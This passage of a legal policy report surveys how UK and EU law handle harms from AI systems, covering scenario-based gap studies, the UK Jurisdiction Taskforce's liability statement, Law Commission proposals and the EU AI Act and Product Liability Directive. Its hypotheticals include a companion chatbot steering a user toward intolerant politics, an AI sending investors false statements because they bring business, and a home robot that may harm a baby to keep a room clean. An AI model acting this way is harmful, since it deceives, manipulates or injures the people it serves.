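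*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025), an article by one of the two institute researchers who commissioned the work, describes the four scenarios. In the first, a mental wellbeing assistant seems sensitive to its user's moods but misses the signs that he is getting worse and never directs him to professional help. In the second, a personal assistant that handles a user's purchases and investments makes choices that harm her finances. In the third, a legal assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice to people on legal aid who are drafting responses to housing or benefits claims, some of whom lose income. In the fourth, an AI companion that chats about everything, including politics, gradually reinforces one ideology until its user's views become more intolerant.

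Smakman reported that an effective route to redress was hard to find in any of the four. In a passage quoted by Wiggin, the institute called the protection in England and Wales "insufficient". It also used a stronger phrase, "no meaningful protection", which appears in MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The milder wording fits the findings better, because several laws did apply, including data protection and consumer law, although they fitted the assistants badly.

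British law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so an app sold as "wellbeing or emotional support" will probably fall outside the definition. Two companies could therefore sell apps that run the same model and give depressed students the same responses, but only the company that advertised its app as a treatment for depression would need to meet medical-device rules.

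Evidence from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices, gives this finding some support. Claire Harrison of the agency gave evidence at a session on AI and mental health. According to Big Innovation Centre's (2026) account of the session, her evidence revealed that the greatest risks in the field come from systems just outside the medical-device boundary. Widening the boundary would have drawbacks, since a definition broad enough to cover every supportive chatbot might also cover a meditation timer.

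Professional rules have a similar limit. Society manages many risks by licensing people in positions of trust, such as doctors, teachers and drivers, but Birtwistle told MPs that nobody can license software in the same way. If a solicitor gives a tenant bad advice about an eviction notice, the tenant can sue the solicitor and can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman for free. The rules for solicitors don't cover an AI assistant that gives the same advice.

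But that gap is older than AI. In England and Wales anyone may give general legal advice, because the law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. A tenant who loses his flat after taking advice from an unqualified neighbour also has no ombudsman to complain to. AI makes the gap matter more because a free assistant could advise a million people, far more than a neighbour would.

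If the tenant sues the developer in negligence, he, unlike the mortgage applicant, probably still has the conversation and can show exactly what the assistant told him. He cannot easily show why it gave that answer. Smakman points out that data protection law entitles him to general information about how the company uses his data, but not to an account of how the assistant worked in his case. He must also prove that the developer fell below a reasonable standard, and nobody has settled what that standard is for a new product. All large language models sometimes make up facts, so a court might decide that a developer who failed to prevent this had still taken reasonable care.

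His own behaviour could then count against him, because the law may expect a claimant to have taken sensible steps to limit his loss, such as checking the advice with someone qualified. But developers design assistants to win users' trust, and people who trust an assistant check its advice less. A design that wins more trust may therefore weaken the user's claim.

Some of the harms also don't match the kinds of loss the law recognises. Negligence law generally compensates a recognised psychiatric illness but not ordinary distress, so the user of the wellbeing app may have to become seriously ill before he has a claim. The user of the political companion has suffered no loss that a court would recognise, and probably doesn't think he has suffered any loss.

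Whether the companion scenario describes a gap is as much a political question as a legal one. People have always influenced each other's opinions, and Parliament has deliberately left most lawful persuasion alone. Smakman accepts that manipulation isn't new, but argues that a company can now do it at scale, through personal relationships with users whose beliefs it has learned, and perhaps for hidden commercial reasons. Newspaper owners also sell opinions at scale, but they print the same words for everybody, so their opponents can read them and reply. Nobody else sees what a companion tells its user, which is a good reason to want more disclosure but a weaker reason to let people sue because a companion changed their minds.

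If ministers use their new powers to bring chatbots under online safety rules, a regulator could act before the wellbeing user comes to harm. Whether he could then claim compensation is a separate matter.

### How much weight the grades can bear

In all seven scenarios AWO has tested, a person is worse off after dealing with an employer, a lender, a government department or an app. None involves a cyberattack or a developer losing control of its model, so the two studies have little bearing on the gaps in prevention that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in November 2026.

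The choice of scenarios also affects the score. Smakman wrote that the team picked situations in which users were vulnerable or the effects reached across society, which is sensible if the aim is to find the worst problems. But the law's failure in all four scenarios doesn't show how often it fails in general. If the team had included a shop whose chatbot misdescribes a kettle, ordinary consumer law would probably have handled that case quite well.

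The Ada Lovelace Institute, which sponsored the study, wanted to find gaps. The project page for its *How can (A)I help?* lists "highlight legal and regulatory gaps" among the project's aims. About a week after the study came out, the institute's Imogen Parker was arguing for AI to be "safe before sale" (Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*). Bad grades help an organisation that campaigns for new rules more than good grades do. AWO, which did the grading, has leanings too. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute sets three tests for AI regulation* describes it as a "data rights" law firm.

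None of this makes the grades wrong. The 2023 set includes a "good" and two "practicals", which a firm determined to find failure could have avoided. The sponsor's summaries call for more caution. Birtwistle told MPs that AWO had found the mechanisms for exercising data rights and human rights "will not function in most cases for most people". That may be true of those rights, which people often have to enforce in court. But in two of AWO's three scenarios the person had another, practical route, which his summary did not convey.

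AWO published a reason with each grade, so other lawyers can argue with it. They might start with enforcement. The firm wrote that the ICO and the EHRC lacked the powers, resources and information to protect people reliably, and added, "They have not always made full use of the powers they have." The EHRC's chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, later attributed its problem more to a lack of capacity than to a lack of powers. If she is right, that part of the problem should be addressed with more funding.

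AWO's labels are imprecise. It used "limited" for one answer to the first question and "low" for another, and it is hard to say how far apart they are. No other firm seems to have graded the same scenarios, though this would be an easy way to check the grades. If a firm that usually defends technology companies gave the benefits chatbot the same marks, they would be much harder to dismiss. Any differences would show which grades depend on the grader.

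A second check would be to grade a human version of each case on the same five questions, with a careless shift manager in place of the shift software, or an unqualified adviser in place of the AI legal assistant. If the human version scores equally badly, the law has a general weakness that AI may make worse. If it scores better, the problem is how the law treats AI. AWO's published grades don't separate these two problems, which need different reforms.

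The method explains why official bodies and campaigners can read the same statutes and disagree. The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum all think existing law applies to AI agents, according to *DRCF*, a note by the law firm Ashurst. AWO would mostly agree, because its lawyers also found laws that applied, but they followed the process to the point where the injured person gives up. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a far more reassuring conclusion about liability in July 2026, but it was considering what a judge would decide once a case had reached court.

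### Counting what the documents mention

MIT's researchers cover a wide range of documents by drawing on AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, maintains and updates this collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. *Introducing AGORA* reports that the archive held several hundred texts at its launch in July 2024.

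In a pilot study, a team from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET used a large language model to rate how well more than 950 AI governance documents cover each type of risk on a standard list (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*). CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, which is a small test for a tool used on hundreds more. The current version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, uses a March 2026 snapshot of more than 1,000 documents, and the team is still validating the classifications.

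The best-covered risks include attacks on AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. "Governance failure" also came near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned in an earlier version of the map, *AI Governance Map*, that the model understood that category too poorly for the result to be used. The least-covered risks, listed in the initiative's *Risk Subdomain*, are the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from several AI agents interacting, the loss of economic and cultural value in human work, the concentration of power, and environmental harm.

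AGORA includes only documents that directly address AI, so the second list is not a reliable guide to gaps in the law. A data centre that pollutes a river breaks American water law whether or not any AI bill mentions water pollution, so a low score for environmental harm shows little about whether the law covers it. AGORA also excludes the Equality Act and the judge-made law of negligence. The count therefore omits most of the law British ministers have in mind when they call AI "already regulated".

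The count can also exaggerate protection. Most of the documents are American, and a large share are federal proposals, many of which will never become law. A bill with a section on biased hiring software adds to the total for discrimination even if it dies in committee. Filtering the map for enacted documents helps, but the team also found that the model tends to record coverage wherever a text uses the language of governance, even if the text only urges agencies to "consider fairness" and carries no penalty. Twenty near-identical bills on deepfakes also add more to the count than one strict statute.

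The map is a better guide to what drafters of AI laws worry about, and the team can easily rerun it as the archive grows. The researchers suggest that a risk may get little coverage because the topic is new or because it doesn't match established regulatory concepts. The least-covered risks are therefore a good place to look for new scenarios. For instance, AWO's seven scenarios don't include a case in which two companies' AI agents interact and hurt a third person, and the map suggests that few legislators have thought much about one either.

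A smaller coding study came closer to measuring protection because it recorded whether each rule was binding. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned the study, a review of standards for AI tools that give legal help directly to the public. The reviewers examined 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK's AI legal tools face a standards vacuum, regulator finds*. They found almost no standards written for such tools, and 58 per cent of the relevant standards they did find were unenforceable guidance. The board reported in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that protection was weakest in identifying vulnerable people, directing them to specialist help and giving them a way to complain.

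Those are close to the weaknesses that AWO found in its legal and wellbeing scenarios, but this time a public body with statutory duties sponsored the work. The board also considered what would happen without the AI, which AWO's method leaves out. About a third of people with legal problems get no help, so an assistant that is sometimes wrong might still leave many of them better off. A rule strict enough to drive free legal assistants off the market would protect the tenant from bad advice but leave him without any help.

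Neither method measures how people fare. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar complaint about the government in its May 2026 report *Measuring Up*, arguing that policymakers write principles and frameworks for AI but pay far less attention to whether they work (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Some of the institute's own grades would be fairly simple to test. For example, AWO called the Financial Ombudsman Service a practical route for people whom a lender's software has wrongly refused. The ombudsman could publish how many complaints about automated refusals it receives each year and how many it upholds. If it received very few, that would support AWO's other grade for the mortgage applicant, a "poor" for her chance of ever finding out that she had been wrongly refused.

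## What legal experts say about liability under English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. It is 130 pages long, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, and sets out who would have to pay under English law when an AI system causes unintended damage.

Matthew Lavy KC and Jacob Turner were among the barristers who wrote the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and part of its job is to promote English law as a way of governing new technology (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). That makes it unlikely to conclude that English law is inadequate.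 The statement isn't binding, but judges have followed the taskforce before. In December 2019 the High Court adopted its month-old statement on cryptoassets when it treated bitcoin as property, in a case about a ransom that an insurer had paid to hackers.

The taskforce covered only private law, under which one person or company claims compensation from another. It left out data protection and regulation, which matter a great deal to the people in AWO's scenarios. Its draft defined AI as "technology that is autonomous", according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* (Cross, 2026) explains that this means systems whose outputs nobody programmed in advance. The definition includes a model that learned from old job applications how to rank new ones, but not a payroll spreadsheet with a wrong formula.

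### Who answers for a machine

Suppose a garden centre rents a robot to restock its shelves, and the robot pulls a stack of pots onto a customer's foot. Because an AI system is not a legal person, she cannot sue the robot, and the garden centre is not vicariously liable for it as it would be for a careless employee. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that vicarious liability can still apply in some AI cases. If a manager carelessly sent the robot out among crowds, against the supplier's instructions, the garden centre would be liable for the manager's mistake.

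According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce looks to contracts first, and to negligence where no contract settles the matter. The rental agreement probably decides whether the garden centre or the robot's supplier pays for the broken pots, and it may cap what the supplier owes. The customer never signed the agreement, so it can't take away her claim. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, no business can use a contract or a notice to avoid liability for injuring someone through negligence.

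The garden centre has less protection than its customer. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that big developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their systems, which often have less money and less ability to prevent harm. The taskforce treats such contracts as the normal way to share out risk. Under the 1977 Act, a garden centre that had accepted a liability cap of one month's rent could often argue that the cap was unreasonable if the supplier had insisted on its own standard terms, but it would have to pay for the lawsuit.

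Negligence requires a duty of care, and in a long supply chain it is hard to say which companies owe one. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, illustrates the problem in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) with a system that helps a hospital diagnose patients. One company supplies a foundation model, another adapts it, a third collects data for the adaptation and a fourth writes the surrounding software. The hospital treats the patient but had little say in the design, while the data company never meets her but may have greatly affected the results. The commission thought the hospital would probably owe her a duty of care, but that it was unclear whether the companies would.

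Courts have dealt with long supply chains before. In 1932 the House of Lords decided that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in his ginger beer, although she had bought nothing from him. The taskforce expects judges to extend the law to AI by the same sort of analogy. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the taskforce's description of English law as a "well-developed flexible common law system".

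Professionals need to know how far to trust the software. In its draft, the taskforce suggested that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an AI system that was extremely good at finding tumours. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members represent injured people, thought the example too simple. Its *A response by the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers* (2026) argues that a doctor would be negligent only once large studies, clinical guidelines and bodies such as the medical royal colleges had made the tool the required standard. The Law Commission raised the related problem of a doctor who overrules a system that diagnoses better than people do and turns out to be wrong. Neither problem seems to need a new statute, because courts already ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, and the answer can change as medicine changes.

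Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement added an analysis of non-delegable duties. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that an education authority owed such a duty to a ten-year-old girl who suffered brain damage in a school swimming lesson, even though a contractor had run the lesson. A hospital probably owes its patients a similar duty, so it could not escape a claim by blaming its software supplier. However, the duty is normally to make sure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, and software doesn't take care in any ordinary sense. A judge might have to decide whether a wrong diagnosis by software counts as careless if a doctor would have been careless to make the same mistake.

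The Law Commission ended its paper with the "potentially radical option" of making some AI systems legal persons, as companies already are. It thought in July 2025 that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify this, but it wanted people to start discussing it. If the robot were a legal person, the garden centre's customer could sue it too, but that would help her only if it had money or insurance. A supplier might be happy for a robot with no money to be held liable instead.

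### Proving carelessness and cause

According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. A person who approves each step could often have prevented the mistake, but if nobody approves the steps, the claimant has to look at how the developer designed and tested the system. British regulation puts most of the burden on deployers, so as systems act more independently, the company that has to pay for the harm may increasingly be one that no regulator supervises closely.

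A developer that was careful may owe nothing even if its system injures someone. The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that has passed a huge number of tests, meets every standard and has never hurt anyone. It then injures a baby while cleaning a living room. The robot may have mistaken him for rubbish, or calculated that the room would stay cleaner if he could not make a mess, but nobody can find out why it happened.

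The maker would probably fail if it argued that nobody could have foreseen this, because negligence requires only that the general type of harm was foreseeable, and a machine that moves around a home might obviously hurt a baby. But the family must also prove a breach of duty, so the negligence claim fails if the maker took every reasonable precaution. The commission does not assume that this result is wrong, because people already cause injuries for which nobody is liable. It would ask whether the gap defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

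A developer could also argue that the system's own behaviour broke the chain of causation between the developer's work and the injury. Defendants usually make this argument about events such as storms or the acts of other people. The taskforce said in its draft that a model's output does not fit neatly into either category. APIL agreed, but warned that if a court accepted that a system's newly learned behaviour had broken the chain, the injured person might have nobody to sue.

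English law protects developers more when a person misuses their system. Courts seldom hold one person liable for a stranger's deliberate wrong, unless that person controlled the stranger or created the danger. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Claimants will argue about what a developer could have foreseen. If a developer's own testers had found that its model would write convincing blackmail letters, the company could hardly argue that such letters were unforeseeable. The victim would still have to persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty of care despite never having dealt with them.

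Some injuries have several causes. In 1956 the House of Lords decided in favour of a steelworker who had breathed in silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He did not have to prove that the dust from that source alone made him ill, only that it had made a material contribution, meaning more than a trivial one. The taskforce added a discussion of this rule to its final statement. The rule could help a patient whose condition worsened because of both a misleading AI report and an overworked ward. She would still have to prove that the misleading report resulted from somebody's carelessness.

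The taskforce also expanded its discussion of contributory negligence, which lets a judge reduce damages if the claimant was partly to blame, as when an injured passenger was not wearing a seat belt. In AI cases, defendants will probably argue that users were partly to blame if they followed a chatbot's instructions despite a warning to check them. It is unclear how much a standard warning below every answer should count against a user when hardly anyone reads it.

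The taskforce's remit excluded deliberate wrongs, but the Law Commission considered crimes that depend on what somebody knew. In one example, a company lets an AI system email investors without human checks, and the system learns that false statements bring in more business. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to attract investment. Nobody at the company read the emails, so it would be difficult to prove that the company knew about the false statements. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which is also difficult if the system behaved well in tests. The commission thought there might be no criminal liability at all. A second company that bought the same system after the scandal became public would be much easier to convict.

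### Software that is not a product

The injured baby's family could also claim under the strict liability rules of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, because the robot is a physical product. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

Parliament has also created strict liability for self-driving vehicles. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. APIL complained in February 2026 that ministers had not listed any vehicle under the Act, so nobody could use it.

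Software on its own mostly falls outside the 1987 Act, which defines a product as goods or electricity. English courts have usually taken goods to mean physical things. A program built into a fridge is therefore part of a product, but the same program delivered over the internet probably isn't a product. According to APIL's response, the taskforce thinks the Act will not cover software unless Parliament amends it.

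Whether AI software is supplied as an online service or inside a physical device could matter a great deal to an injured patient. Suppose a hospital's online service for reading chest scans marks a woman's tumour as an old scar, the radiologist accepts the reading, and her treatment starts a year late. If a responsible body of radiologists would also have accepted the reading, the radiologist was not negligent. The hospital is liable if it chose or used the service carelessly, and perhaps under a non-delegable duty. The developer may owe her a duty of care, but she has to prove that it built or tested the service carelessly. If everyone took reasonable care, she will probably bear the loss herself, apart from whatever the NHS and the benefits system provide. If the same program had come inside a scanner, she could have tried a claim against the scanner's maker without proving fault.

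She might lose that claim too. A program that misses fewer tumours than radiologists do may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, even though it missed hers. She would also have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome. In 2005 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent after his doctor negligently failed to refer him for tests. He would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, so in law the doctor had not caused the loss. The same rule would apply if software made the mistake.

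### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission is reviewing the 1987 Act, and its concerns include the need to cover software. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) also warned that a victim may have no claim for a fault that emerges after supply, because courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied. This matters for AI systems that change through use or updates.

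The Law Commission's consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The table lists the main provisional proposals from the commission's *Product liability* page and the problems they address.

| Provisional proposal | Problem under the present law |
|---|---|
| Treat software, AI systems and design features of online platforms as products, and downloads as a form of supply | The Act covers goods and electricity, so it probably misses online diagnostic services |
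| Extend liability to online marketplaces, fulfilment companies and makers' authorised UK representatives | The maker may be abroad and difficult to sue |
| Set out a clearer framework for deciding what is defective | Courts lack a settled list of things to consider |
| Presume a defect, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption, and share the risk in cases of exceptional difficulty with evidence | A claimant may be unable to examine the software |
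| Create a framework for psychiatric harm | The Act counts mental impairment as injury but gives no test for it |
| Compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data | The Act covers injury and damage to property, which probably leaves out deleted files |
| Cover property with both private and professional uses | The Act covers only property that the claimant uses mainly for private purposes |
| Restart the time limit after a producer substantially modifies a product, and allow 25 years for latent harm | Claims normally expire ten years after supply, even if a later update caused the fault |

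The new definition of a product would close the threshold gap that excludes the hospital patient. The presumption of defect would help with redress, though much depends on how judges interpret "exceptional". Developers cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. The presumption would apply to many AI claims if judges regard that as an exceptional difficulty, but to few if they regard it as normal for the technology.

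The user of the wellbeing app in AWO's scenarios might benefit, because he could claim for psychiatric harm without proving that the developer was careless. The nurse with the leaking roof would not, because none of the main proposals covers purely financial loss.

Any change is some way off. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to bring a bill to Parliament. The 1987 Act came ten years after the commission's first report on the subject. Change will probably come sooner in Northern Ireland, which will adopt the EU's new product liability rules, including their coverage of software, by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

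Ministers may also use the commission's review when deciding who should be liable for cyber breaches. In the October 2026 Budget, the government promised to consult on this question in 2027, and *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that this work will build on the review.

### Having a claim and being able to bring it

The taskforce and AWO agree more than their conclusions suggest. AWO also found that the people in its 2023 cases had reasonable rights to redress on paper. The taskforce considers whether a claimant who already has a lawyer and enough evidence to start a case has a legal route to compensation, while AWO considers whether an ordinary person could get that far. Because the taskforce's job was to explain the law as it stands, it counts a right in the law's favour even if few people can use it.

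The two exercises differ in scope, which explains some of the contrast. The taskforce left out most of the laws that protect AWO's mortgage applicant, so its statement is a poor guide to her legal position.

The taskforce and its critics do disagree about proof. The taskforce accepts that AI systems are opaque, but argued in its draft that a claimant may not need to know what went wrong inside a physical product. If a fridge catches fire and burns down a house, it argued, the owner has to show only that the fridge was defective, regardless of whether the AI or a capacitor failed. It suggested that in other cases courts may approach causation differently where evidence is hard to get, though it "remains to be seen" whether they will do so for AI. The taskforce conceded that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants have to prove causation, according to the Law Gazette.

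In 2002 the House of Lords relaxed the rules on proving causation for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. It allowed them to claim against any employer who had negligently exposed them, even though science could not show whose fibres had caused the disease. Judges have kept that exception narrow. The asbestos claimants could also prove that each employer had been careless, but a person injured by an opaque AI system often cannot prove carelessness.

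APIL replied that solicitors have to decide whether to take a case long before a judge rules on it. If nobody knows how courts will treat causation, a firm that accepts an AI case takes a large risk, and many injured people will not find a lawyer. APIL also expected the fridge's maker to blame the AI chip and tell the owner to sue a foreign manufacturer. This is one of its weaker arguments, because the 1987 Act makes the producer of a finished product liable for defects in its components. Its point about access to evidence is stronger. If the fridge overheats after a software update, the owner has to show that the fridge was defective and that the extension lead did not start the fire, but she probably has only the burnt fridge and not the code.

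The Law Commission, which unlike law firms has no clients to attract, makes similar points. A victim may have to prove why a system produced a particular output, which could require expensive experts, and developers may protect the technical details as trade secrets. Judges can order a company to disclose documents, sometimes even before a claim begins, but the claimant has to pay a lawyer to apply. Personal injury claimants who lose don't usually have to pay the other side's legal costs, so the hospital patient would face less financial risk than most claimants. The nurse's £900 claim would go through the small claims procedure, where even the winner usually can't recover a lawyer's fees, and expert analysis of the lender's model could cost more than she lost.

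APIL's members earn their living from claims, so they would benefit from rules that made claims easier to win. They also know which cases solicitors turn away, and the barristers who drafted the statement seldom see those cases.

Victims could share the cost of suing by claiming together, but English procedure makes this difficult. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, by the left-leaning think tank IPPR, argues that this procedure thwarts people who try to take technology companies to court. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim against Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, because the law required proof of the damage each user had suffered. APIL asked the taskforce for guidance on whether the current group litigation rules suit AI cases.

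The taskforce's confidence depends on judges adapting the law case by case, but Mandagere notes that very few AI cases have reached the courts. The snail case, Donoghue v Stevenson, reached the House of Lords only because May Donoghue's lawyers worked without pay and she swore that she was not worth five pounds, which freed her from providing security for the other side's costs. The manufacturer died soon afterwards and the claim was settled, so no court decided whether there had been a snail in the bottle.

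## What the European Union's reviews of its own law found

Before the European Commission proposes a major law, its officials normally have to write an impact assessment. They describe the problem, estimate what would happen if the EU did nothing, compare the costs of several options and explain why the member states can't solve the problem alone. A panel called the Regulatory Scrutiny Board then reviews the draft and can reject it. Officials also evaluate laws already in force, sometimes several at once in a "fitness check".

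This procedure makes officials look for gaps, which nobody in the British government seems to have done for AI as a whole. It also gives them an incentive to find some, because officials who conclude that existing law is good enough have nothing to propose. The board provides some check on this. In December 2020 it rejected the first draft of the impact assessment for the AI Act, and it did not approve a revised version until March 2021.

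Commission officials also check whether differences between national laws get in the way of the EU's single market, a question British studies have no reason to consider. They have to show that such differences are an obstacle because most EU legislation on AI relies on the EU's power to make that market work. If a Portuguese company must study 27 sets of liability rules before it sells a program that reads X-rays, the Commission sees a problem even if all 27 would compensate an injured patient.

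### From a surgical robot to a new regulation

For the first of the AI reviews, the Commission asked a group of independent lawyers whether member states' liability rules could cope with AI and other new technologies. The group concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) that national rules gave victims "at least basic protection", much as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would conclude about English law seven years later. But the group thought some deserving victims would still go without compensation, because the technology is complex and hard to predict, changes through updates and learning, and can be hacked.

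Like AWO, the group used hypothetical cases. In one, a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, although the hospital has taken every precaution. If a human assistant had made an equivalent mistake, the hospital would have had to pay. The group argued that the hospital should be liable for the robot on the same terms, so that patients don't lose claims when hospitals replace staff with machines. An English judge might or might not reach the same result through a non-delegable duty.

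The group also wanted strict liability for operators of technology that poses an increased risk in public places, with compulsory insurance in some cases. It saw no need to make machines legal persons, an option the Law Commission later raised for discussion in England. The group did not measure how often victims went uncompensated, so its report is better evidence of weaknesses in legal doctrine than of how much harm those weaknesses cause.

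In February 2020 the Commission published its own report on safety and liability, together with a white paper on AI. It found that product safety law focused mostly on the moment of sale, although a machine that learns or receives updates can become dangerous later. It also found that it was unclear how the law applied to software sold on its own, and that few safety rules dealt explicitly with harm to mental health, such as the stress of working beside a humanoid robot.

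On liability, the Commission already had its 2018 evaluation of the Product Liability Directive, the 1985 law behind Britain's Consumer Protection Act. Researchers had found several hundred claims across the EU between 2000 and 2016. About half of those that failed did so because the claimant couldn't prove the defect or its link to the damage. Many cases involved ordinary products such as cars and medicines, so proof was already a serious obstacle before AI made it worse.

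The 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act drew on a public consultation with 1,215 responses. In it, 42 per cent of respondents wanted a new legal framework for AI, another 33 per cent thought existing laws might need changes and only 3 per cent considered existing law fully sufficient. These figures are a poor measure of the gap because respondents volunteered and many had an interest in the outcome. The assessment's legal analysis is more useful. Officials argued there that authorities lacked the powers, procedures and resources to check whether AI systems respected safety rules and fundamental rights, which is mostly an enforcement gap.

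The officials also estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, comply with the rules, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. They expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk. They could say much less about the value of the benefits in euros, because nobody knew how many people AI systems had wrongly turned down for jobs or loans.

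On its web page about the Act, *AI Act*, the European Commission still calls existing legislation "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". For example, it says people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it may be difficult to tell whether an employer's software has treated an applicant unfairly. That is a redress gap, but the Act is mostly designed to prevent unfair decisions, not to compensate people for them.

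### The AI Act and its later deadlines

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, harmful manipulation, and using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Britain to ban the last of these too.

The next category is high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, marking exams and scoring credit. Developers of these systems have to manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers have fewer duties. The rules for limited-risk systems are mainly about transparency. For example, a company has to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Most other systems have few or no specific rules.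 Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which apply however their customers use the models.

The current dates are on the timetable published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
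| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline (Cooley, 2026).

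Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the official reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have the standards and assessment procedures that would tell them how to comply. Because of the delay, the lender of a nurse in Lyon or Cologne will not owe her the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027, more than six years after officials told the EU that existing law was inadequate. Until then she has to rely on much the same kinds of law as the nurse in England, plus a new consumer credit directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, someone whose credit check involved automated processing can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review.

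### How the new Product Liability Directive works

The EU deals with compensation in a different law, Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes it as the main EU system of no-fault liability for harm involving AI. The new directive solves several of the problems that the woman with the missed tumour would face in England.

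Suppose she lives in the EU, and her hospital bought the scan-reading service after the directive took effect. Software now counts as a product, so she can bring a claim against its developer without proving carelessness. Austria's draft law explicitly treats software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable for defects in that software.

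If the developer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, and if there is neither, a company that stores and dispatches the product. A distributor can also become liable if she asks it to name someone in the EU she can sue and it fails to do so within a month. These rules suit physical goods better than cloud software, which needs no warehouse and often has no importer.

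Next she needs evidence. Once she has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), judges must also be able to order a company to present its evidence in a form that people can easily understand, which may mean compiling new documents instead of just handing over server logs.

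The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

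The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and mentions claimants who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This partly settles, for the EU, whether the ordinary opacity of a large model creates enough difficulty to trigger the presumption, a question the Law Commission's proposal leaves to English judges. Finland and Sweden have drafted an even easier test. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

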